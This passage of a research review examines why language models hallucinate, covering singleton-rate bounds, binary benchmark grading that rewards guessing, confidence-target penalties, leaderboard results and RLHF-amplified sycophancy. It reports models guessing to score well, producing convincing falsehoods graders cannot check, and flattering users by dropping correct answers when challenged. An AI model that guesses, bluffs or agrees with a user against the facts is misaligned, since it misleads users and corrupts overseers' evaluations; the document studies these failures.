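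Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions. In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, so that no amount of reasoning recovers one answer from the rest. The training text sometimes gives the answer and sometimes says "I don't know". A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method whatever produces a model with

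$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N} - \delta ,$$

where $W$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Suppose the training text has 100 million examples and 20 million of them are birthdays that appear nowhere else. The singleton rate is 0.20. There are 364 wrong dates per person, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.0055. The third is about 145.5 divided by 10,000, or 0.0146. The error rate is then at least 0.18 minus $\delta$, which Kalai and colleagues round up slightly in their informal version, that the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. With a million examples and the same singleton rate, the bound falls to about 0.08 minus $\delta$. With 10,000 it is below zero and gives no information.

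The errors fall on birthdays that the text never gave, and the singleton rate estimates how often those come up. They don't have to fall on the singletons themselves, which a model may well have memorised. Training can't depend on answers it never encountered, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were chosen after training ended. Any classifier is then wrong about them half the time on average. Its errors amount to half the share of unseen facts, and doubling them gives the whole share.

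In the supplement to their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that nearly attains the bound. It memorises every answer in the training text. On other questions it abstains exactly as often as the text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the birthday case its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so no proof could raise the lower bound by much. This model also shows why removing falsehoods from the training text and adding abstentions wouldn't be enough. A calibrated model learns how often the text abstains, which need not match how often the model itself lacks the answer.

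### Testing the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it, and trained each on 10,000 film entries listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is half the rate expected of a perfectly calibrated model, but the models' miscalibration also rose, and the theory subtracts miscalibration from the expected rate.

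The results are in the predicted direction, but bigram models are a crude test. They predict each item from only the one before it, so they can join parts of two true entries that share a genre. This weakness, rather than rare facts, probably caused some of their false entries.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with less repetition again hallucinated more. They also tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately making the models miscalibrated. Late in the training of T5-Small, on data with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, probably because the model became overconfident about the repeated facts and so produced fewer low-confidence statements.

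The 40% figure has received more weight than it deserves. In GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, the same late repetition increased hallucination. Repetition at the start of training reduced it by only 8 to 10%. All four models are tiny by current standards. The paper's two listed reviewers, "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech, also appear to be Kalai and Vempala themselves. The study supports a link between repetition and hallucination in small models, but it doesn't establish how much of a large model's error rate the singleton rate explains.

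In the T5-Small run without the intervention, accuracy on prompted questions kept improving while hallucination in free generation stayed high. Miao and Kearns conclude that training improves accuracy rather than reducing hallucination unless someone intervenes. If that holds for larger models, more training on the same objective would not necessarily remove these errors.

### Errors that more data would not fix

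Invented references fit the singleton explanation badly, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper. Authors publicise their work, so a typical article should appear on web pages, in CVs and in other articles' reference lists. References should therefore have a low singleton rate, yet models are notorious for inventing them. The theorem only sets a minimum, so this doesn't contradict it, but something else must cause many of these errors.

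They suggest that the model stores the information poorly. A neural network is a less reliable record of publication titles than a database built from the same text. This is plausible, but they offer no measurement that would distinguish it from other explanations, such as post-training encouraging models to supply references.

Poor models do cause errors in simpler cases, where one can prove it. A trigram model, the dominant kind in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose it has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". In both cases it sees only "out of", so it can't match "her mind" and "his mind" to the right sentences, however much text it trains on. For questions with exactly one right answer among $C$ choices, Kalai and colleagues prove that

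$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G),$$

where $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$ is the lowest classification error that any model of that type can reach. Here $C$ is 2 and the lowest classification error is one half, so the trigram model gets at least half of these completions wrong. Letter counting, as in the DEEPSEEK example, is a milder modern case.

Kalai and colleagues list three more causes. Some questions are too hard to compute, such as what an encrypted message says when the key is unknown. Others differ from anything in the training data, a problem called distribution shift. Their example is whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, which is an odd choice because the riddle is well known. The third cause is false training text, which leads to imitative falsehoods. The theorem assumes there is no such text, which would presumably raise error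 rates.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Two papers from 2024 suggested that supervised fine-tuning adds errors of its own. Gekhman and colleagues, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, reported the pattern mentioned earlier, in which hallucination fell and then rose. Kang and colleagues, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, linked increased hallucination to unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

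A likely reason is that a model can lower its loss on an unfamiliar example in more than one way. Suppose the example answer gives the birthday of someone who wasn't in the model's earlier training data. The model can memorise the date, which affects one question. It can also become more likely to give a date when asked for one, which affects every question about a birthday it hasn't learned. Developers who fine-tune on another model's answers, as Olmo 3's developers did, may have this problem without noticing, because the other model may have learned facts that theirs hasn't.

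Later work makes this look less specific to fine-tuning. Miao and Kearns cite a 2025 study by Zucchet and colleagues, *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?*, in which models learning invented facts during pretraining stalled for a while and became less accurate as new facts came in. The models learned faster when some facts recurred frequently. Miao and Kearns also saw a benefit from repetition when they fine-tuned models on invented biographies. Every fact was new to the models, but they hallucinated less when the facts recurred. Unfamiliar facts therefore seem to do less harm when the model sees them often enough to learn them.

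### What abstaining costs

All of this supports the claim that errors arise before anyone scores an answer. Whether it also shows that training doesn't reward those errors depends on $\delta$.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the training text in the birthday case always gives a date. The model knows the birthdays that make up 80% of the questions and says "I don't know" to the other 20%. It never errs, but its outputs no longer match the text, which gives dates for those people too. The probability above the threshold is 100% for the model and 80% for the training distribution, so $\delta$ is 0.20. That cancels the singleton rate, and the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues make the general point that a model that makes no errors in a setting like this must be miscalibrated.

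Abstaining lowers the probability a model assigns to the true answer. If the model doesn't know a birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss on the true date is 5.9. If it puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% over the dates, its loss is 10.5. Abstaining on the 20% of questions whose answers the model doesn't know therefore adds about 0.92 to its average loss over all the questions. Pretraining applies this penalty because a fact that appears once is still unknown to the model when the loss on it is computed.

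Pretraining can therefore reward guessing by the score-comparison test. A wrong date is still a mere mistake once the model has learned the right one, but when the model can't produce the right date, it scores better by spreading probability over the possible dates than by abstaining, because one of them is correct. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the abstract of their 2026 paper that next-word prediction itself rewards unwarranted guessing. The statistical view and the incentive view therefore overlap.

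Someone who holds the statistical view could reply that "guessing" misdescribes what a base model does. Giving each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is a sensible forecast of what the next document will contain. It becomes a false assertion only when a developer draws one date from the forecast and shows it to a user as an answer. This seems right about the base model, and is a good reason not to describe pretraining as teaching a model to bluff. But the model that later answers users' questions starts from the same weights, and so starts with a tendency to supply a date.

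The theorem also doesn't explain errors that remain after post-training, which can move a model away from the distribution of its pretraining text, making $\delta$ large and the bound uninformative. The 2026 paper argues that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should abstain where the text would have given a date. To do that, it would have to distinguish the facts it has learned from the ones it hasn't, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activations carry some of that information. The statistics therefore explain why DeepSeek-V3's base model would have produced false birthdays, but not why the finished chatbot still did.

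### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli made a much stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), arguing that no language model can be free of hallucination. Their argument uses computability theory, which studies what algorithms can and can't compute. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues set out a version of the argument in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). They list all the models as $h_0, h_1, h_2$ and so on, and all possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on. They then define the correct answer to $s_0$ as something other than $h_0$'s output, the correct answer to $s_1$ as something other than $h_1$'s output, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one input.

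The construction is valid, but it defines the correct answers to make the proof work, and they need not have anything to do with birthdays or anything else people ask about. Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, but the printed proof of this has a slip. It matches input $k$ to model $k \bmod (k+1)$, which is always $k$, so again only one input is designed to make each model fail. Using a sequence in which every model's number appears infinitely often would fix the proof.

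The argument from the halting problem uses a real question, whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly for every program. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, one could list the right answers for those in a table and use the model for the rest, which would give an algorithm Turing proved can't exist. So any model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

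The model in the proof has no way to say "I don't know", and this omission is the main point of dispute. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, using a database of questions and answers plus a calculator. It would answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold, do calculations such as 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else. In OpenAI's post about the paper, they state that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. Mohsin and colleagues anticipate this reply and object that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness".

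If a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact, an incomplete answer isn't one. Under that definition, Kalai and colleagues are right, and the impossibility proofs show only that no model can answer every question correctly, which both sides accept. The proofs also give no hallucination rate, so they can't explain why one model hallucinates three times as often as another.

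Under Kalai and colleagues' theorem, a model must be miscalibrated to avoid hallucinating. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether miscalibration would be enough, using Kalai and Vempala's original framework, which has no prompts or abstentions. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model must innovate when many facts are missing from that data, and a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones. If only one unseen statement in 365 is true, about 364/365 of the probability that a model assigns to unseen statements should fall on false ones. Adding training text doesn't by itself prevent hallucination if the model keeps producing statements that the text doesn't contain.

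This result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly state a sum it has never seen. New statements are therefore not always guesses, but where there is no pattern to learn, a model that has to say something can avoid falsehoods only by repeating what it has read.

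Other theoretical work finds a similar trade-off between avoiding errors and covering the full range of valid outputs. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies an algorithm that sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new strings in that language. If the algorithm is allowed to keep making errors forever, up to a fixed rate, it can handle collections of languages that it otherwise couldn't, and higher permitted rates allow still more. These idealised languages are far from chatbots, but the result supports the same conclusion as the birthday case. A model can avoid hallucinating by answering less, and developers who want it to answer more have to accept some errors.

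## The view that grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Many chatbots still guess after post-training, even though they can say "I don't know". The statistics of pretraining don't explain this, and Kalai and colleagues attribute it to how the field grades its models. Most evaluations give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Developers optimise their models to do well on these evaluations, and an unsure model scores better by guessing. On this view, many of the falsehoods that survive post-training are guesses that the grading rewarded.

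Imagine two models that each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, Model A responds "I don't know", while Model B guesses and gets 3 right. B scores 73 and A scores 70, so an accuracy leaderboard ranks B first, even though B gave 27 false answers and A gave none.

This also makes hallucination harder to fix than most bad habits. Kalai and colleagues compare it with chatbots' overuse of "Certainly" as an opening word. A developer can fix that by adding one test, because dropping the word barely affects any other score. But abstaining lowers the score on almost every accuracy test, and Kalai and colleagues say in OpenAI's post about the paper that there are hundreds of these. They don't think adding hallucination benchmarks will be enough while the existing tests still penalize abstaining, so they want the field to change how it scores those tests.

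### Why abstaining never wins under binary grading

The formal core of the argument, Observation 1 in the paper, concerns a single question $c$. Let $\mathcal R_c$ be the plausible responses to it and $\mathcal A_c$ the abstentions among them. A grader $g_c$ is binary if it gives some responses 1 and the others 0, with 0 for every abstention. The model knows that the grader is binary but not which responses earn the point. Its beliefs about this are a probability distribution $\rho_c$ over possible graders. Whatever those beliefs are,

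$$\mathcal A_c \cap \underset{r\in\mathcal R_c}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb E_{g_c\sim\rho_c}\left[g_c(r)\right]=\emptyset .$$

In words, no abstention is ever among the responses with the highest expected score.

The proof adds up each response's chance of earning a point. The total is at least 1, because every possible grader gives a point to at least one response, and never to an abstention. Since there are only finitely many responses, at least one of them must have a chance above zero. Its expected score is therefore above zero, while an abstention's is exactly zero.

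"Sometime in autumn" would be a true answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, but it earns no credit if the grader accepts only a date, so binary grading favours false precision as well as guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that even when the model has a search engine, binary grading still rewards guessing whenever the search doesn't turn up a confident answer.

Observation 1 shows that the incentive favors guessing, but not how strongly. The expected gain from a guess is its chance of being right, which is negligible for a birthday and considerable on a multiple-choice test. A model that knows half the answers on a test with four options per question can raise its score from 50% to 62.5% by guessing the rest. With ten options, guessing raises it to 55%. The incentive is therefore strongest on multiple-choice tests, where a wrong guess is least like a hallucination such as telling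 a user a false birthday. The proof identifies the best strategy for a test-taker who understands the rules, but it does not establish whether training finds that strategy or whether the habit of guessing carries over to conversations.

### The review of ten benchmarks

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several benchmarks, three of which they share. SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam are single benchmarks with their own leaderboards. Together, the four leaderboards cover ten different benchmarks.

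| Benchmark | What it contains | How it scores a response | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Hard science questions | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | 23 tasks from a larger collection | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
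| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions from dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Instructions such as a ban on commas | A program checks each instruction | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 real software problems | The code passes its tests or fails | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | A language model scores it from 1 to 10 | Partial |

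Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading, although IFEval combines several binary checks into one score. The exception is WildBench, whose rubric may still favour a hallucination over "I don't know". It gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair one with flaws such as factual errors. Kalai and colleagues inferred from this wording that abstentions would score low, and they don't report scoring any with the rubric.

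Kalai and colleagues chose a small sample of evaluations for their influence. HELM contains hundreds of evaluations, and some give credit for "I don't know". One of them, BBQ, tests for social bias. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The correct option is that one can't know. Observation 1 doesn't apply to such questions, because an abstention earns the point. But the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues picked are the ones developers follow. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

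A language model does some or all of the grading for Omni-MATH, MATH, Humanity's Last Exam and WildBench, and it sometimes marks a wrong answer as correct. A model that bluffs can therefore be rewarded for a false answer.

### Confidence targets

The paper's remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than $t$ confident, where $t$ is called the confidence target. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points.

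Suppose the model's chance of being right is $p$. The expected score of an answer is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty therefore makes the instruction true, in the sense that a model that wants the highest score should answer when its chance of being right is above the target and abstain when it is below. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, the numbers are:

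| Target $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at $p=0.6$ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

At a target of 0.75, for instance, the expected score is $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$. The first row is ordinary binary grading, and the row for 0.5 uses the +1, −1 and 0 scoring from the eight-answer example.

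The paper mistakenly gives the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2. The formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two-thirds. A model with a 70% chance of being right should abstain at a target of 0.75, but with a penalty of 2 it would expect to gain 0.1 points by answering. The paper also states the abstention rule backwards, with the model abstaining when its chance of being right is greater than the target. Santosh Vempala, speaking for Kalai and colleagues, gave the rule correctly in a talk released in December 2025.

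Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams use or have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Hallucination researchers have used them too, but Kalai and colleagues found that these researchers rarely told the model what the penalty was. When the penalty is unstated, a model that answers less often does better if the penalty is harsh, and one that answers more often does better if it is mild. No single model is therefore best under every penalty unless it is always right. If the instructions state the penalty, one model can be best under all of them by adjusting how often it answers. The particular penalty then matters less, and an evaluator could even choose it at random.

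Kalai and colleagues call this adjustment behavioural calibration. An auditor can test for it by giving the model the same questions with different targets and comparing the error rates. At a target of 0.9, a behaviourally calibrated model should get fewer than about one in ten of the answers it gives wrong. The model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number, which can produce stilted replies such as the paper's example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

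### How a penalty changes the rankings

A small penalty for wrong answers reverses the accuracy ranking of two models in OpenAI's SimpleQA results. In the run that OpenAI's post reports, o4-mini was two percentage points ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. The two models tie when the penalty is about 0.04 points, which corresponds to a confidence target of about 4%. So o4-mini is the better model only for someone who prefers an answer with a 1-in-25 chance of being right to no answer.

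Neither score is impressive, since a program that always said "I don't know" would get 0. But Kalai and colleagues don't report telling the models about a penalty, and being told about one might have changed the models' answers.

A larger test from late 2025 did discourage guessing in its instructions. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics from law to software engineering. They told the model to answer only if it was confident, and added that abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a confidence target of 0.5, although the prompt doesn't include a number.

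Of the 36 models in the original test, only three scored above zero. A model that abstained from every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation of their metric, but it also reflects how the models answer. A model that answers only when it is more likely than not to be right should get more answers right than wrong, and 33 of the 36 did not. One of them attempted 42% of the questions, and the rest attempted at least 65%.

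Scores have risen a great deal since then. In October 2026, the company replaced the questions with a new set of 3,000, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The table gives scores for both sets, but they aren't directly comparable. Most of the figures for wrong answers are approximate because they are calculated from the accuracy, net score and "hallucination rate" that the company publishes.

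| Question set and date | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Original, November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Original, November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| Original, August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 |
| Original, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 37 |
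| New, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| New, October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses that weren't correct. GPT-5's rate of 81% therefore means that when it didn't give the correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. By this measure, the later leader on the original questions was no more cautious than the earlier one. Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of about 49%, while Claude Fable 5, listed as the leader by August 2026, had a rate of about 63%. Claude Fable 5's net score was far higher mainly because it answered far more questions correctly. The questions it missed were probably harder, but that should have been a reason to abstain more often.

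OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guessed even more. The newsletter writer karozieminski reported that it answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy on the benchmark up to then, and that 86% of its remaining responses were wrong answers. About 37% of all its responses were therefore false.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, another leading model, answered about nine percentage points fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore has the higher net score despite its lower accuracy. The two would tie if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.54 points, which corresponds to a confidence target of roughly 35%, so the choice between them depends much more on the user than the choice between the two OpenAI models did. Gemini 4 Argon, a related model, had a hallucination rate of only 4%, but its net score was outside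 the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Developers' reports are harder to compare. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of an internal set of hard factual questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The card's key metric is correct answers minus wrong ones, so Anthropic already penalises guessing in at least some of its evaluations. The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. The rate could have fallen because the model knew more or because it answered fewer questions, and we would need its accuracy and abstention rates to tell which.

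### Whether leading benchmarks have changed their scoring

Some scoring has changed, mostly through new benchmarks rather than new rules for old ones. Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into an overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. It says that in version 5.0.1, accuracy on the AA-Omniscience benchmark counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucinations on it for another 5%.

These weights discourage a strong model from blanket guessing. If a model knows 60% of the answers and abstains from the rest, it earns 6 points for accuracy and the full 5 for not hallucinating. If it guesses on the rest instead, it gains at most 4 points for accuracy and loses all 5 for not hallucinating, because every response that isn't correct is now wrong rather than an abstention. A weak model that knows only 20% of the answers could still gain by guessing if more than about 63% of its guesses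 were right, though a model that guesses that well arguably should answer.

Elsewhere in the index, abstaining mostly earns nothing. HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, asks the model for a confidence score but grades the answer as right or wrong. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets command-line tasks, gives credit only if the model's work passes every test. Together, the two benchmarks make up 20% of the index, more than AA-Omniscience does.

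Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark outside the index, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, that gives no credit for a task if the work contains a material hallucination, even if the rest is excellent. But a model presumably also scores zero for handing in nothing, so it still risks nothing by guessing when unsure. Setting a confidence target would require negative scores or some credit for abstaining.

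Kalai and colleagues proposed writing the confidence target into the instructions of established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, and none of these changes quite does that. The Intelligence Index comes closest, since it includes a penalty for hallucination in a headline ranking.

### Objections and replies

Unlike a training reward, a benchmark score doesn't change a model's weights, and Kalai and colleagues concede in OpenAI's post that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Any effect has to come through developers, who compare versions of a model and keep the data, methods and checkpoints that score best. If guessing raises scores, they end up keeping the versions that guess. This is plausible when the margins are small. The top three accuracy figures on the new AA-Omniscience questions are 68%, 67% and 66%, so even a few lucky guesses could change the order. But the paper argues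 for this link without measuring it. It has no data on how any developer chose between versions, or on whether the rejected ones abstained more.

In a talk on behalf of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala made the stronger claim that post-training itself penalises "I don't know" as badly as errors. That would make the link between training and guessing direct. The claim is accurate for reinforcement learning with binary rewards, but not for preference training. Researchers have tested the direct link by changing the penalty during training, but those experiments can't show how much leaderboards influence developers.

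Some evidence also suggests that developers can resist the pressure to reward guessing. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, and Google released models that abstain often while most benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. A defender of the view could reply that it predicts pressure towards guessing, which a determined developer can overcome by accepting some loss of accuracy. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to test, because the view is then consistent with both a model that guesses and a model that abstains.

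Another objection is that a model may not know its chance of being right, in which case no target can help it decide when to abstain. Results on Humanity's Last Exam give some reason to worry about this. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed the benchmark, every reported accuracy was below 30%, and most models had calibration errors above 70%. If a model is 95% confident in answers that are right only 20% of the time, it will answer at a target of 0.9 and lose an average of 7 points per question.

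However, the model only has to tell whether its chance of being right is above or below the target, and misjudging a chance close to the target loses few points. At a target of 0.5, answering with a 45% chance of being right loses 0.1 points on average. The loss is larger at high targets, and the same shortfall of five percentage points loses half a point at a target of 0.9. Kalai and colleagues also argue that it can be easier to know one's limits than to know the answers. A small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to work out how confident it is. The example is persuasive about whole subjects, but less clearly applies to a single birthday, where a model may have read thousands of others and has to notice that this one is missing. The calibration errors above 70% come from models that may not have been trained to report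 their confidence, so they are weak evidence about what such training could achieve.

Ordinary users hardly ever state a confidence target. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction doesn't specify a nine-point penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the target could go in the system message, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before the conversation starts, but the developer would still have to choose a number. The ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer is likely to do, which they call impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. They argue for stating the target because no single model is best without one, yet most conversations have no stated target. A benchmark with stated targets could reward a model for following them without changing how it behaves when none is stated.

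Finally, Wei Xing objected in The Conversation in 2025 that users may not want a chatbot that often says "I don't know". On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained from 52% of the questions. If people abandon a chatbot that abstains this often for one that always answers, its developer has a commercial reason to prefer guessing, whatever the benchmarks reward.

One reply is that a model can abstain without flatly refusing to answer. Kalai and colleagues list hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking a question as other ways to signal uncertainty. Many people who ask about a birthday would be satisfied with "sometime in autumn". Vempala, speaking for Kalai and colleagues, also noted that the target could change with the context, so a chatbot might guess freely in a pub quiz but hardly ever about medicine.

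The objection weakens the remedy more than the claim that guessing is rewarded. If it is right, guessing is rewarded both on leaderboards and by customers, and rescoring the benchmarks would remove only the first incentive. The second incentive would also change which false answers training is likely to reinforce. A user who can't check a date may be happy with a wrong one, and if that user's rating goes into preference training, the model is rewarded for a falsehood.

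## The view that graders pay for false answers that look good

On the third view, paid raters, reward models and automated judges reward falsehoods they can't check, just as users do. These graders often can't or don't check an answer, so they score it by how it looks and reward a false answer that looks better than an honest one.

A penalty for wrong answers doesn't remove this incentive, because the grader has to recognise a wrong answer to penalise it. If convincing falsehoods fool the grader, more training against that grader can also make them more common, and a more capable model may be better at producing them. Under binary grading, by contrast, a model has less to guess about as it learns more answers.

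Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, in which a model goes along with what the user believes. Sycophancy is convenient to study because the experimenter can choose a false belief and put it in the prompt.

### Human preferences for agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and named India instead. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged like this. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when users suggested a wrong answer in their question, even hesitantly.

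*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tested whether human raters had encouraged sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data in which people had marked the one they preferred. GPT-4 compared the responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression on these features correctly predicted people's choices in 71.3% of unseen pairs, roughly matching a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the most predictive features, but its effect was modest, as no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

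Accuracy and agreement with the user conflict when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and used Claude 2's reward model to score responses to users who stated them. It scored a sycophantic response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison was uneven because the sycophantic response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the bare correction gave no explanation, so favoring detail could account for much of the result. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

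Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers weren't the users who held the false beliefs, so flattery is an unlikely explanation. They probably couldn't tell which of two well-written arguments was right, as the third view predicts.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy doesn't evaluate how people perceive the responses. This is a fair criticism of claims about flattery, but it matters less for hallucination, because an answer that changes from China to India is false however the user perceives it.

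### When optimisation increases agreement

A grader that usually prefers the truth can still make sycophancy worse on some questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They assume that training finds the best trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. The trained model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$ is then

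$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. In other words, training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false claim with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over its agreeing responses, and $m_0$ the average over its corrections. After training, the probability of agreeing is

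$$p'=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0},$$

which is higher than $p$ exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. If the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time and every agreeing response scores one point more than every correction, agreement rises to 40% at $\beta=1$ and 65% at $\beta=2$. If agreeing responses score one point less, agreement falls to 8% at $\beta=1$. If the model never agrees to begin with, the reward has nothing to amplify.

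A grader can score agreeing responses below corrections on average and still make agreement more common. Suppose that all corrections score 0, 90% of agreeing responses score −1, and the most persuasive 10% score 3. Agreeing responses then average −0.6. Weak optimisation, with $\beta=0.1$, lowers agreement slightly, from 20% to 19%. But at $\beta=1$ agreement rises to 37%, because training shifts probability towards the few persuasive responses. A developer who looked only at average scores, or at a short trial run, would wrongly conclude that this grader discourages agreement.

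Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, added a mistaken claim from the user, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They also optimised against the reward model by sampling several responses from an ordinary model and keeping the highest-scoring one. Larger samples increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher on average, and reduced it on the others.

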